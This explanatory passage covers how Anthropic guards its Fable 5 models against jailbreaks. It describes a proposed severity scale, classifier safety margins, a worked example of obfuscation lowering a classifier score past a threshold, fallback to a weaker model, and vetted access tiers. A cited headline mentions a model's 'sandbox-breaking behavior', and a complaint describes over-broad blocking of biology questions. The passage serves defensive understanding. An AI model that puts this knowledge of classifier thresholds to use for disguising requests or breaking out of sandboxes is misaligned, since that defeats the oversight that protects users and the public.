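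The incident also led Anthropic to propose a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, with scores for how much an attack adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Unreliable output lowers the first score, so a cipher that makes the target model give only garbled answers would count as less serious. The first score can also fall as existing tools improve. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because ordinary security scanners detect the flaw.

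Such a scale can help developers decide which attack to address first and help governments decide when to act. Anthropic described it as an early draft and was still working on it with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### A wider safety margin

Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The cybersecurity classifiers aim to block clearly malicious work, such as writing ransomware, and work that both attackers and professional testers do, such as developing exploits. They also block a large share of lower-risk requests, including some to find vulnerabilities that other tools can already detect.

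A margin can help against an obfuscation that hides only part of a request's meaning. Suppose a classifier scores a harmful request at 0.95 in plain form and 0.60 when someone disguises it. The disguised request gets through if the threshold is 0.80, but the system blocks it if the threshold is 0.50, even though nobody has identified the disguise. A better obfuscation might lower the score to 0.10, and neither threshold would block that.

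Anthropic argues that the margin also limits the damage from many successful attacks. A minor jailbreak may get an answer to a borderline request while the system still blocks the dangerous ones. This works only if the easiest attacks reach the borderline material first. A universal jailbreak would cross the whole margin and get answers to dangerous requests too.

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Users who trigger a false alarm therefore get the weaker model's answer. Anthropic reports in Fable 5's system card that, because of this fallback, the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complains that a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions also went to the weaker model.

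The arrangement reduces what an attacker gains by getting past Fable 5's classifiers. If an attacker would spend up to 3 hours to get an answer from Opus 4.8 and up to 5 to get one from Fable 5, getting past the classifiers is worth only the extra 2 hours. An obfuscation that takes 3 hours is then not worth the effort, although it would be if the alternative were no answer. The operator must still make sure that the weaker model can safely answer the requests it receives.

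### Different access for different users

The text of a request often doesn't reveal whether the person has a legitimate purpose. A hospital's security team and a criminal may ask for a test of the same system in the same words. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authority. No decoder can recover this information because it isn't in the message.

Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to Mythos, and everyone else gets Fable. Stricter public classifiers do less harm when experts have another way to do their work. However, the vetting takes time, and an independent researcher may find it harder to pass than a large company does. An attacker might also steal a verified account or work for an organisation that has one. thezvi notes that even ordinary users of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

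Later models have kept this structure while Anthropic has tried to reduce the false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more blocking than on Claude Opus 5. The company kept a wider margin because the new model was more capable at cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, describes a temporarily wider margin and safeguards about as robust as those of Fable 5.1. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for either model. That doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks, since critical is the highest level on its proposed scale.

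In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic had also expanded its verification programmes for both fields, and says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop could mean that the classifiers had become more accurate or that the company had narrowed its safety margin. Only new adaptive tests at the new threshold can show whether the system has become easier to defeat.
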